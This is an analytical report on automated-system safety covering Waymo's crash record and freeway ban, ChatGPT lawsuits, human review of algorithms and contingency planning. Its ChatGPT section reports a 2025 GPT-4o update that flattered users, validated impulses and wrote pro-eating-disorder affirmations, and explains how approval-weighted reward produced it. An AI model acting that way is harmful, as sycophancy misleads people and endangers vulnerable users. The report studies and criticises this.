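An 82 per cent reduction means Waymo's crash rate is 18 per cent of the human one. Waymo's rate is the number of crashes it had to report to NHTSA divided by the miles its cars drove with nobody at the wheel. The human rate comes from police crash records and estimates of traffic in the same cities. Waymo's researchers adjust the human rate to match the areas where the cars drive, because some streets are more dangerous than others. They also allow for minor crashes not reported to the police.

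Waymo's own safety researchers make this comparison, though they have published versions of it in peer-reviewed journals. The most uncertain part is the human crash rate, which depends on incomplete records. But even if human drivers crashed only half as often as Waymo estimates, Waymo's figures would still show a reduction of 64 per cent in injury crashes and 90 per cent in serious crashes.

A study with the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of police records. It found that Waymo's taxis, in 25.3 million miles of driving, had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than human drivers would have had. It is reassuring that the two kinds of data agree, although Waymo staff helped to write this study too.

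There is less independent evidence. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) describes an analysis of federal data that found Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Its accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year, but it also put more cars on the road. The analysis supports the claim that Waymo is improving, but it does not compare Waymo with human drivers.

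The comparison with human drivers has other limits:

- **Freeways.** Public freeway rides began only in November 2025, so most of the miles behind Waymo's record come from ordinary streets. The record is weak evidence about driving at 65 mph.
- **Deaths.** About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. A California State Assembly paper puts Waymo's driving from 2023 onwards at 61.5 million miles, over which average drivers would be involved in less than one death. Even a perfect record over that distance would prove little.
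- **The choice of driver.** The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or very old. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver would want a comparison with the taxi driver, whose record may be better than average.
- **Near misses.** The calculation counts crashes. None of the 11 freeway incidents that autumn involved a collision, so they have no effect on the crash rate. Blocking a fire engine has none either.

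The last point explains how Waymo's record can be accurate and the DMV's ban justified. Waymo's cars may be very good at avoiding collisions and still endanger road workers, who rely on drivers staying out of closed lanes. A collision there could easily be fatal.

The evidence supports keeping the cars in service on city streets, because replacing them with human drivers would probably lead to more injuries. Taking them off freeways does much less harm, because passengers can still make most of their journeys by slower roads. It does move more driving back onto streets with pedestrians, but Waymo has its best record there.

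Former safety board chair Robert Sumwalt told CBS News that self-driving cars should meet a higher standard than human drivers (*California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). One reason for a higher standard is that a single software fault, unlike one driver's bad habit, can affect thousands of cars.

### Reports, permits and the loss of Cruise

Companies that run automated vehicles must report crashes to NHTSA. A typical report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, concerns a Waymo in Austin that had slowed to a stop for a pedestrian while turning right. It records that the car's speed was 0 mph, that the automated system was on, and that there was damage but no injuries. These details let outsiders check who was moving, and the reports provide much of the data for the crash comparison. But a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone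 doesn't produce a crash report.

NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative. In May 2024 it began examining 22 reports about Waymo, including 17 collisions, and closed the case after the company updated its software. The school-bus violations show the weakness of closing a case at that point. NHTSA would learn more by waiting several months to see whether the incidents stopped.

California also controls permits. The DMV decides whether and where driverless cars may operate, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates their passenger service. In November 2025 the DMV extended Waymo's permitted area to the whole Bay Area and nearly all of Southern California. Waymo then asked the CPUC to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the expansion (*Advice Letter 0004*, 2026). CPUC staff issued their decision in August, nearly nine months after the DMV's (CPUC, 2026).

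The most drastic use of these powers was against Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, but its software did not detect that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do for safety after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet, making her injuries worse.

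The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month and said the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise never restored its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

The DMV has been more selective with Waymo, banning it only from the roads where the problem arose. Partial restrictions like this are easier to impose early because the regulator doesn't have to choose between ignoring a fault and closing a business.

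California's freeway ban will stay until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken "effective corrective actions", according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, an Associated Press report in The Straits Times. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, who can take over if a car heads for a closed lane. The DMV could ask how many closures these cars have encountered and how often the specialist had to step in. To be 95 per cent confident that the software misses fewer than one closure in 5,000, Waymo would need about 15,000 encounters without a miss. Because repeated trips past the same cones would reveal little, those encounters should include closures with unfamiliar layouts and some that police set up without warning.

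## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model behind its chatbot, ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI had an earlier version it could return to, and it withdrew the update within days. Waymo did not have that option for its freeway problem, because its older software had the same fault.

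Researchers call this fault *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Bloomberg's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

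ChatGPT is a learned model and makes no formal decisions, but people act on what it tells them. Too much praise for a poem does little harm, but someone who wants to stop taking a medicine, or who believes that aircraft are following them, may need an answer they won't like. People with delusions may also have stopped confiding in anyone who disagrees with them, which would make a chatbot that agrees especially dangerous.

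### How a thumbs-up can reward flattery

OpenAI describes the training of each update roughly as follows:

1. It takes a model already trained on a large amount of text and trains it further on examples of good answers.
2. It gives the model a prompt and has it write answers.
3. It scores the answers with several *reward signals*, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.
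4. It adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often means an answer was wrong, so the signal is useful. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a weak business idea. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user approval has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are:

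Frank answer = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w

Flattering answer = 0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

The flattering answer scores higher once *w* exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model can come to favour flattery if the developer gives approval a little too much weight, even when nobody intends that result.

OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The changes included fresher data and better use of memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that removes one change at a time, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

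### Favourable tests and uneasy testers

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving and, late that night, changed its standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published its first explanation |
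| Friday 2 May | Published a longer one |

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results were generally good. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users who had the update seemed to like it.

Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand had said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before release, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but this work was not yet part of the release process.

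OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a vague sense of unease. It released the update, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The user trial was a weak check on this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had used in training. If users tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a more flattering model will score well in both training and the trial. Averages also hide problems in rare conversations. Suppose users approve of 80 per cent of answers in 1,000 conversations. An update makes ChatGPT friendlier, which raises approval to 82 per cent in 980 ordinary conversations, but it gives dangerous advice in the other 20. Even if all 20 users press thumbs-down, overall approval rises to 80.4 per cent, and some of them will probably press thumbs-up because the advice was what they wanted to hear.

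The OpenAI safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a crime. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but it did not formally treat a model's personality as a reason to stop a release.

### Rollback as a safeguard

OpenAI rolled the update back quickly because it runs ChatGPT on its own systems and had kept the previous version. It could replace the model for everyone, and users did not have to install anything. The Department of Veterans Affairs, by contrast, had not kept the old rules of its faulty calculator, so it could not work out when the errors began.

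OpenAI also had a faster, partial remedy. It could change the *system prompt*, the standing instructions it adds to every conversation, without retraining the model. OpenAI did this on Sunday night to reduce the worst of the flattery while it prepared the full rollback. Changing the prompt first was a good decision because the rollback took a day to carry out safely.

Monitoring was slower. OpenAI watched early use for two days before it was clear that something was wrong, while users were already complaining. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a weekend was long enough for many bad answers. Pausing the release after it reached the first few per cent of users would have limited the number, but only if OpenAI had been measuring sycophancy during the pause.

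Restoring the old model also could not undo what people had already done on the new one's advice. In its two accounts, OpenAI does not mention looking for conversations in which the update had encouraged something dangerous, or contacting the users involved. It also does not estimate how many answers were sycophantic, so the update has no published failure rate. Searching private conversations raises privacy concerns, but OpenAI could have shown a notice to everyone who had used ChatGPT that weekend, asking them to reconsider any advice it had given about their health or other serious decisions.

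Programmer Simon Willison had found the first explanation "relatively thin", but Willison (2025) compared the second to a good report on a service outage. In it OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- It would block a release over problems such as deception or personality, even when the evidence was only a tester's judgement and the user trial looked good.
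- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle.

The second promise matters most because it directly addresses the decision that went wrong, but it still depends on OpenAI to act against its own favourable figures. In its first explanation, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That remedy is less convincing because flattery can keep people satisfied for a long time.

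### Flattery in other chatbots

Independent experiments suggest that the withdrawn update was an extreme case of a common problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared how 11 leading models and people responded to similar accounts of personal behaviour. The models endorsed the user's actions 50 per cent more often than the people did, including when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone.

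They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. This strongly supports the idea that user ratings can hide sycophancy, because the people misled by the flattering answers rated them more highly. But the experiments measured people's intentions after short conversations about ordinary disputes, so they don't show what happens to someone with psychosis over several months.

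*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on factual questions about mathematics and medicine, then challenged their answers. The models gave way in about 58 per cent of cases, but that figure overstates the harm, because in about 44 per cent of all cases they moved to a correct answer. They moved to a wrong one in 15 per cent.

### How many users show signs of distress

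Six months after the rollback, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. It also reported how much better an October update to GPT-5 handled difficult test conversations.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Answers meeting OpenAI's standard in automated tests, August to October GPT-5 |
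|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% fewer | 27% to 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% fewer | 77% to 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% fewer | 50% to 97% |

These shares are small, but OpenAI claimed over 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025. Of 700 million users, 0.07 per cent is about 490,000 people a week and 0.15 per cent is just over a million. The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice.

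The estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. People had psychosis and suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed, and any service with hundreds of millions of users will receive messages from some people who have them. The percentages would look the same even if a chatbot made some of these people worse and persuaded others to get help.

The estimates are also uncertain because the conditions are rare. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms in its detection system to find enough real cases. Suppose 0.07 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 80 per cent of them while wrongly flagging just 0.07 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 0.13 per cent of users, nearly twice the true share, and fewer than half of the users it flagged would actually show those signs. OpenAI's announcement does not give its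 detector's error rates.

OpenAI could get better evidence on whether a model causes psychosis or mania from the trials it already runs before each update. It could give a new model to 100,000 randomly chosen users and keep another 100,000 on the old one. At the estimated rate, about 70 people in each group would show signs of either condition in a week. If 105 people in the new model's group did, chance would be an unlikely explanation. OpenAI would still have to check that the new model was not just getting people to talk more openly about symptoms they already had.

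There are also reasons for caution about the improvements in the table. OpenAI chose test conversations that its earlier models handled badly, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT fails in normal use. OpenAI also recruited the clinicians, who agreed with each other on 71 to 77 per cent of ratings. On the hardest conversations about psychosis and mania, the new model gave 39 per cent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, which is still about three-fifths as many. The automated scores look much better, but they compare two versions of GPT-5 and use OpenAI's definition of a good answer.

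### The lawsuits and OpenAI's defence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and later confided in it about suicidal thoughts. PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* reports that when he called ChatGPT his only friend in March 2025, it replied that his brother knew only the side of him that Raine chose to show, while it had "seen it all" and was still his friend. Raine died by suicide in April 2025, before the faulty update came out.

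His parents sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They allege that OpenAI has technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*).

OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI argued that Raine had shown risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Claims Journal, 2025). It also blamed his "misuse" of the product, since its terms prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

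The history of suicidal thoughts is relevant because it makes what would have happened without ChatGPT harder to know. The misuse argument is weak on safety grounds, whatever its legal merit, because people in a crisis will not consult the terms of service, and OpenAI knew that users brought such problems to ChatGPT. The 100 referrals could help either side. They suggest that the software often detected the danger, much as Waymo's cars detected the school buses, so the important evidence is what ChatGPT wrote between the referrals.

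The Raine case also shows a limit of the rollback. OpenAI returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, but the complaints against the company are largely about GPT-4o's ordinary behaviour rather than the withdrawn update. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old in Montreal, died in July 2025, two months after the rollback. Her mother's suit alleges that Carrier had expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times since January 2024 and that OpenAI's safety systems never intervened (IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*).

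In February 2026 a judge grouped 12 cases from across California into one proceeding (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). The plaintiffs who requested the grouping listed "heightened sycophancy" among ChatGPT's alleged design defects, along with its memory and human-like manner. By July there were about two dozen cases, and lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The number of suits, like the number of recorded incidents, is a poor measure of how often ChatGPT causes harm, because lawyers file suits in batches and the allegations vary widely in kind and strength. One man says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence.

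A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability and would have to show that a defect caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states sued in October, mainly alleging that the company made unfounded claims about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged. OpenAI's account of April 2025 describes a mistake in training. But a company that trains its model to win approval may end up with a chatbot that people find hard to leave, whether or not it intended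 to.

### Protections added since

By October 2025 OpenAI had expanded ChatGPT's referrals to crisis lines, added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and introduced parental controls. When a conversation becomes sensitive, ChatGPT can now switch it to a model that OpenAI considers safer. This fallback applies to a single conversation, so OpenAI can replace a model where the danger is greatest without withdrawing it from everyone.

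OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to its standard tests before release, which fills much of the gap in testing that the April update exposed. The company reports that its models stayed over 95 per cent reliable in a set of long, difficult conversations. This matters because the people in these lawsuits often used ChatGPT for months.

Sometimes the safest option is to suspend one person's access. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended after his former girlfriend alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). Suspension protects people at risk from the user, but suddenly losing access could itself harm someone who is suicidal, and a handover to a person would be safer.

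The newer protections may still have failed in at least one case. A Lebanese family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations with their 15-year-old son, who had told it he was thinking of suicide and died in April 2026. No court has tested the allegation. OpenAI could make its own claims easier to check by letting clinicians it does not pay examine a random sample of high-risk conversations, with names removed, and publish how often ChatGPT's answers were unsafe.

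## Whether human reviewers catch automated errors

Human review is probably the safeguard that organisations promise most often, and the EU's AI Act relies on it to protect fundamental rights. In experiments, however, reviewers miss many of a system's errors and add some of their own. Wrong advice from the system can make them less accurate than they would have been alone. Organisations may also go ahead when reviewers do notice a problem, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it released a ChatGPT update that flattered users, although some testers had sensed that something was wrong.

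### What a reviewer needs

To catch an error, a reviewer needs enough time to look for it, information that could reveal it, the skill to recognise it, the authority to change the result, and a reason to disagree. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes several systems whose reviewers lacked one or more of these.

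Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to override the algorithm, but they had too many cases, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

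According to the EDPS, Robodebt staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but their managers set targets for the number of notices, not their accuracy. An employee who stopped to question a debt would fall behind. HMRC's temporary staff mainly lacked information, because they worked without the payroll check.

### When review adds errors

A reviewer can err by accepting a wrong output or by reversing a right one. The table shows what happens to 1,000 yes-or-no decisions when a hypothetical reviewer catches 40 per cent of a system's wrong outputs but also reverses 5 per cent of its right ones.

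| | System wrong 2% of the time | System wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 8 | 80 |
| Right outputs reversed | 49 | 40 |
| Wrong after review | 61 | 160 |

The same person removes a fifth of the bad system's errors and triples those of the good one. The good system produces 980 right outputs, so even a small tendency to reverse them does a lot of damage. If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of wrong outputs the reviewer catches and *r* the share of right outputs the reviewer reverses, review reduces the number of errors only when:

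e × c > (1 − e) × r

The break-even error rate is r ÷ (c + r), which here is 0.05 ÷ 0.45, or about 11 per cent.

When a system is accurate, avoiding wrong reversals matters more than catching more errors. If a system gets 20 of 1,000 decisions wrong, a reviewer who caught all 20 but reversed 5 per cent of the correct decisions would leave 49 errors, more than if there had been no review. A reviewer who caught only 40 per cent of the errors but reversed just 0.5 per cent of the correct decisions would leave about 17.

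This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. If a wrong output leads police to detain an innocent person and a mistaken reversal loses them one lead, review may be worthwhile even at 2 per cent. The first error would have to be more than about six times as bad as the second (49 ÷ 8).

Real reviewers can also do much better than the invented one. About nine in ten overrides at the Department of Veterans Affairs were warranted, whereas only 8 of the invented reviewer's 57 reversals of the good system are right.

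### Fair and unfair advice on whom to hire

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. They ran the experiment online for the European Commission's research centre in 2023:

1. They recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants". Each added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. Each also received a loan in a game played for real money and chose how much to repay.
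2. They trained machine-learning models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models left both out.
3. They asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had advice from a fair model and a third had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

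The professionals followed advice from the fair and generic models to the same extent, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair model removed this bias, while the generic model reversed it, putting women at a disadvantage. The generic model also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair model did not reduce nationality bias, because the professionals still acted on their own preferences.

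Even when a model's advice clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this tendency to disregard a machine's advice as *algorithm aversion*. The professionals ignored the advice too often to earn more from it, but they still absorbed some of its bias. Even a weak influence can change the overall result if it pushes everyone in the same direction.

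Most of the reviewers would have earned more by always following the AI. This result probably overstates how good the software was, because the researchers had trained the models on the same applicants the reviewers assessed.

The professionals also had little at stake, since they earned about €4 to €6 on average and nobody got or lost a real job. Someone who has to defend a hiring decision to a colleague may take more care, or may feel safer agreeing with the software. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 volunteers from the experiment said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The group was small, but their answers suggest that a reviewer may notice discrimination and still have no reason to object.

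### When medical advice is wrong

Medical experiments can measure automation bias more directly, because their questions usually have a right answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, participants interpreted images before and after seeing an AI's verdict and a heat map.

| Change in accuracy after AI feedback | All participants | Students |
|---|---|---|
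| AI was right | +13.4 points | +13.0 points |
| AI was wrong | −4.8 points | −9.6 points |

If the AI were right 95 per cent of the time, the students' accuracy would rise by about 12 points on average, which is a good reason to give people such tools. But that gain does not show that people will catch the tool's mistakes, because when the AI was wrong, participants did worse than they had on their own. A hospital that judges by how well its staff read images without AI will therefore overestimate how many of the AI's errors they will catch.

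The AI in this experiment seems to have been wrong in nearly four cases out of ten, judging by the students' overall gain of 4.4 points. A tool that is rarely wrong might make its users even less watchful, though they would also be right to trust it more.

Experience does not fully protect reviewers from being misled by automated errors. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and radiologists at every level of experience were susceptible.

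Explaining the advice doesn't reliably help either. In another experiment the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, and their choices got worse when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. People also defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This is a problem because organisations often buy software for the tasks that people find hard.

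### Do doctors lose the skill to check?

Reviewers may also get worse at a task once software does part of it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they performed without AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so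 chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But Poland also suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The doctors may have been busier, and their new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for over a third of patients.

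Two of the study's own results add to the doubt:

- With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, which is still below the old rate without it. This would be odd if AI helps doctors and nothing else had changed.
- Much of the fall came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The 14 men went from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could be chance. An unusually high rate in one period often falls in the next without any change in skill.

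*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the study by Budzyń and colleagues. They have since described their work as hypothesis-generating.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The trial counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

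| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Their later rate did not differ significantly from their first one after adjustment for the patients they saw.

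Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect could be temporary, which would fit a lapse in attention better than a loss of skill. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have depended on it.

The Norwegian trial does not rule out a real loss either, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and others to work without it, then compare both groups with the AI switched off.

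Hospitals do not need to wait for that trial before acting. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, recommends scheduled practice without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it. Those audits would also show whether the doctors could still take over if the software failed.

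### Can a reviewer excuse a bad system?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. If people can't reliably catch a system's errors, the requirement mainly gives an agency a way to justify software it should not have used. It also gives the agency an employee to blame when the software fails. Green would require the agency to show in advance that the system suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works.

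IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe or wrong. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the system's providers relied on oncologists to spot the mistakes, but many lacked the time to challenge it or understood it too poorly to do so.

The example of the invented reviewer supports the same conclusion. Review helps most when the system is bad, but it still leaves 160 wrong decisions in every 1,000. An agency could truthfully say that its staff had corrected 80 errors even though the system was still unfit for use.

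The usual reply is that human oversight works under the right conditions. The EDPS adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues: the reviewer must be able to intervene, have the relevant information, be free to act on it, and intend to reduce the risk to the people affected. HMRC's pilot came close to meeting them, because experienced staff checked payroll records before anyone stopped a family's payments.

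That reply is correct, but it also supports Green's view of who should bear the burden of proof. The organisation sets the caseload, buys the screens, writes the targets and decides what happens to an employee who disagrees with the software. It is therefore in a good position to test whether its reviewers catch errors before it relies on them, which few of the people affected could do.

### Designing better review

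One common proposal is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's. The EDPS reports that some radiology departments encourage this to reduce automation bias. Participants in the radiography experiment also answered first and still became less accurate after wrong advice, so this is only a partial solution. But the organisation can use the recorded decisions to check how often the software changes reviewers' minds and whether those changes are improvements. The practice is less suitable for decisions that must be made within seconds.

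Another way to test reviewers is to plant errors. Some X-ray screening systems insert fake images of threats at unpredictable times and immediately tell operators whether they spotted them. A benefits agency could do the same with made-up claims and wrong recommendations, as long as it removed them before anyone sent a letter. If a team caught 40 of 100 planted errors, its true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 30 and 50 per cent. The weakness of this method is that planted errors resemble failures somebody has already thought of.

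Tracking how often staff override the software takes less work, but the results are harder to interpret. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS thinks this raises doubts about whether officers were using independent judgement. That may be right, but if the system was wrong in 5 per cent of cases, a perfect reviewer would also agree with it in 95 per cent. The invented reviewer agrees with the good system in 94 per cent of cases but triples its errors. To tell good reviewers from bad ones, an auditor has to recheck a sample of both accepted and overridden decisions, preferably using evidence the reviewer did not have.

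The results should then go back to the reviewers, because it is hard to improve at a task without feedback or guidance. Participants in the Commission's experiment complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and they wanted more guidance on when to override.

A second reviewer can help if the two work separately. Suppose a reversal requires the agreement of two people like the invented reviewer, and their mistakes are unrelated. With the good system, they would correct about three of the 20 errors and add between two and three. This is a tiny improvement for twice the work, but much better than tripling the errors. In practice, reviewers' mistakes are often related, as when two police officers compare the same pair of similar faces.

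Smaller caseloads give reviewers more time for each case. A reviewer with 200 cases in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, and one with 50 has more than eight. The EDPS cites aviation research suggesting that time pressure can worsen automation bias, but this research does not show how many more errors a benefits officer would catch with six extra minutes. An agency could measure this by planting the same errors in large and small caseloads.

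The agency could also reduce caseloads by sending reviewers only the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose the good system marks 50 of its 1,000 outputs as uncertain, and those 50 contain 12 of its 20 errors. By checking only those, the hypothetical reviewer would correct about five errors and add about two, leaving 17 instead of 61. This depends on the software identifying the cases it is likely to get wrong, which the EDPS warns that many systems can't do reliably. The agency should therefore also check a random sample of the other 950 outputs, because the eight errors among them would otherwise go unnoticed.

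## Contingency plans and the rules that require them

A reviewer can correct a single wrong decision, but when a system is getting thousands wrong, someone has to switch it off and keep the service going another way. The service also needs a fallback if the system stops working. European and American rules now require parts of a contingency plan for some automated systems. Their requirements for stopping a system are generally stronger than those for replacing it, although replacing it is often harder and more expensive.

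### What goes into a plan

An organisation that depends on an automated system needs to:

1. Set a measured trigger, such as an error rate in a weekly sample, at which it will stop the system. HMRC had no such figure for wrongly suspended child benefit.
2. Name a person who may stop the system without asking permission, and a deputy for when that person is away.
3. Keep a fallback, with enough trained staff to do at least the urgent work.
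4. Notify the people affected, the other organisations that rely on the system, and the regulators.
5. Preserve records of the software version, its inputs and its outputs before anyone repairs it.
6. Find the people whom the fault has harmed, correct their cases and compensate them.
7. Test the repaired system before restarting it.

Trading firms must have a kill switch, but a kill switch covers only the second item. Whoever uses it also needs to know what stopping the system will do, since a driverless taxi that halts at a junction creates a new problem.

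IAPP's *AI incident response plans*, guidance from a professional body for privacy specialists, suggests checking whether employees currently know who can make the "no-go" decision. It also recommends testing a repaired system particularly for the harm the incident caused. A general accuracy test could easily miss a fault that affects one group of claimants.

Earlier test results may no longer apply after a repair. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence of reliability holds only for the exact configuration that was tested. If the repair changes the model, its data or the tools it uses, the organisation has to retest whatever the change could affect.

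### One flight plan stops two systems

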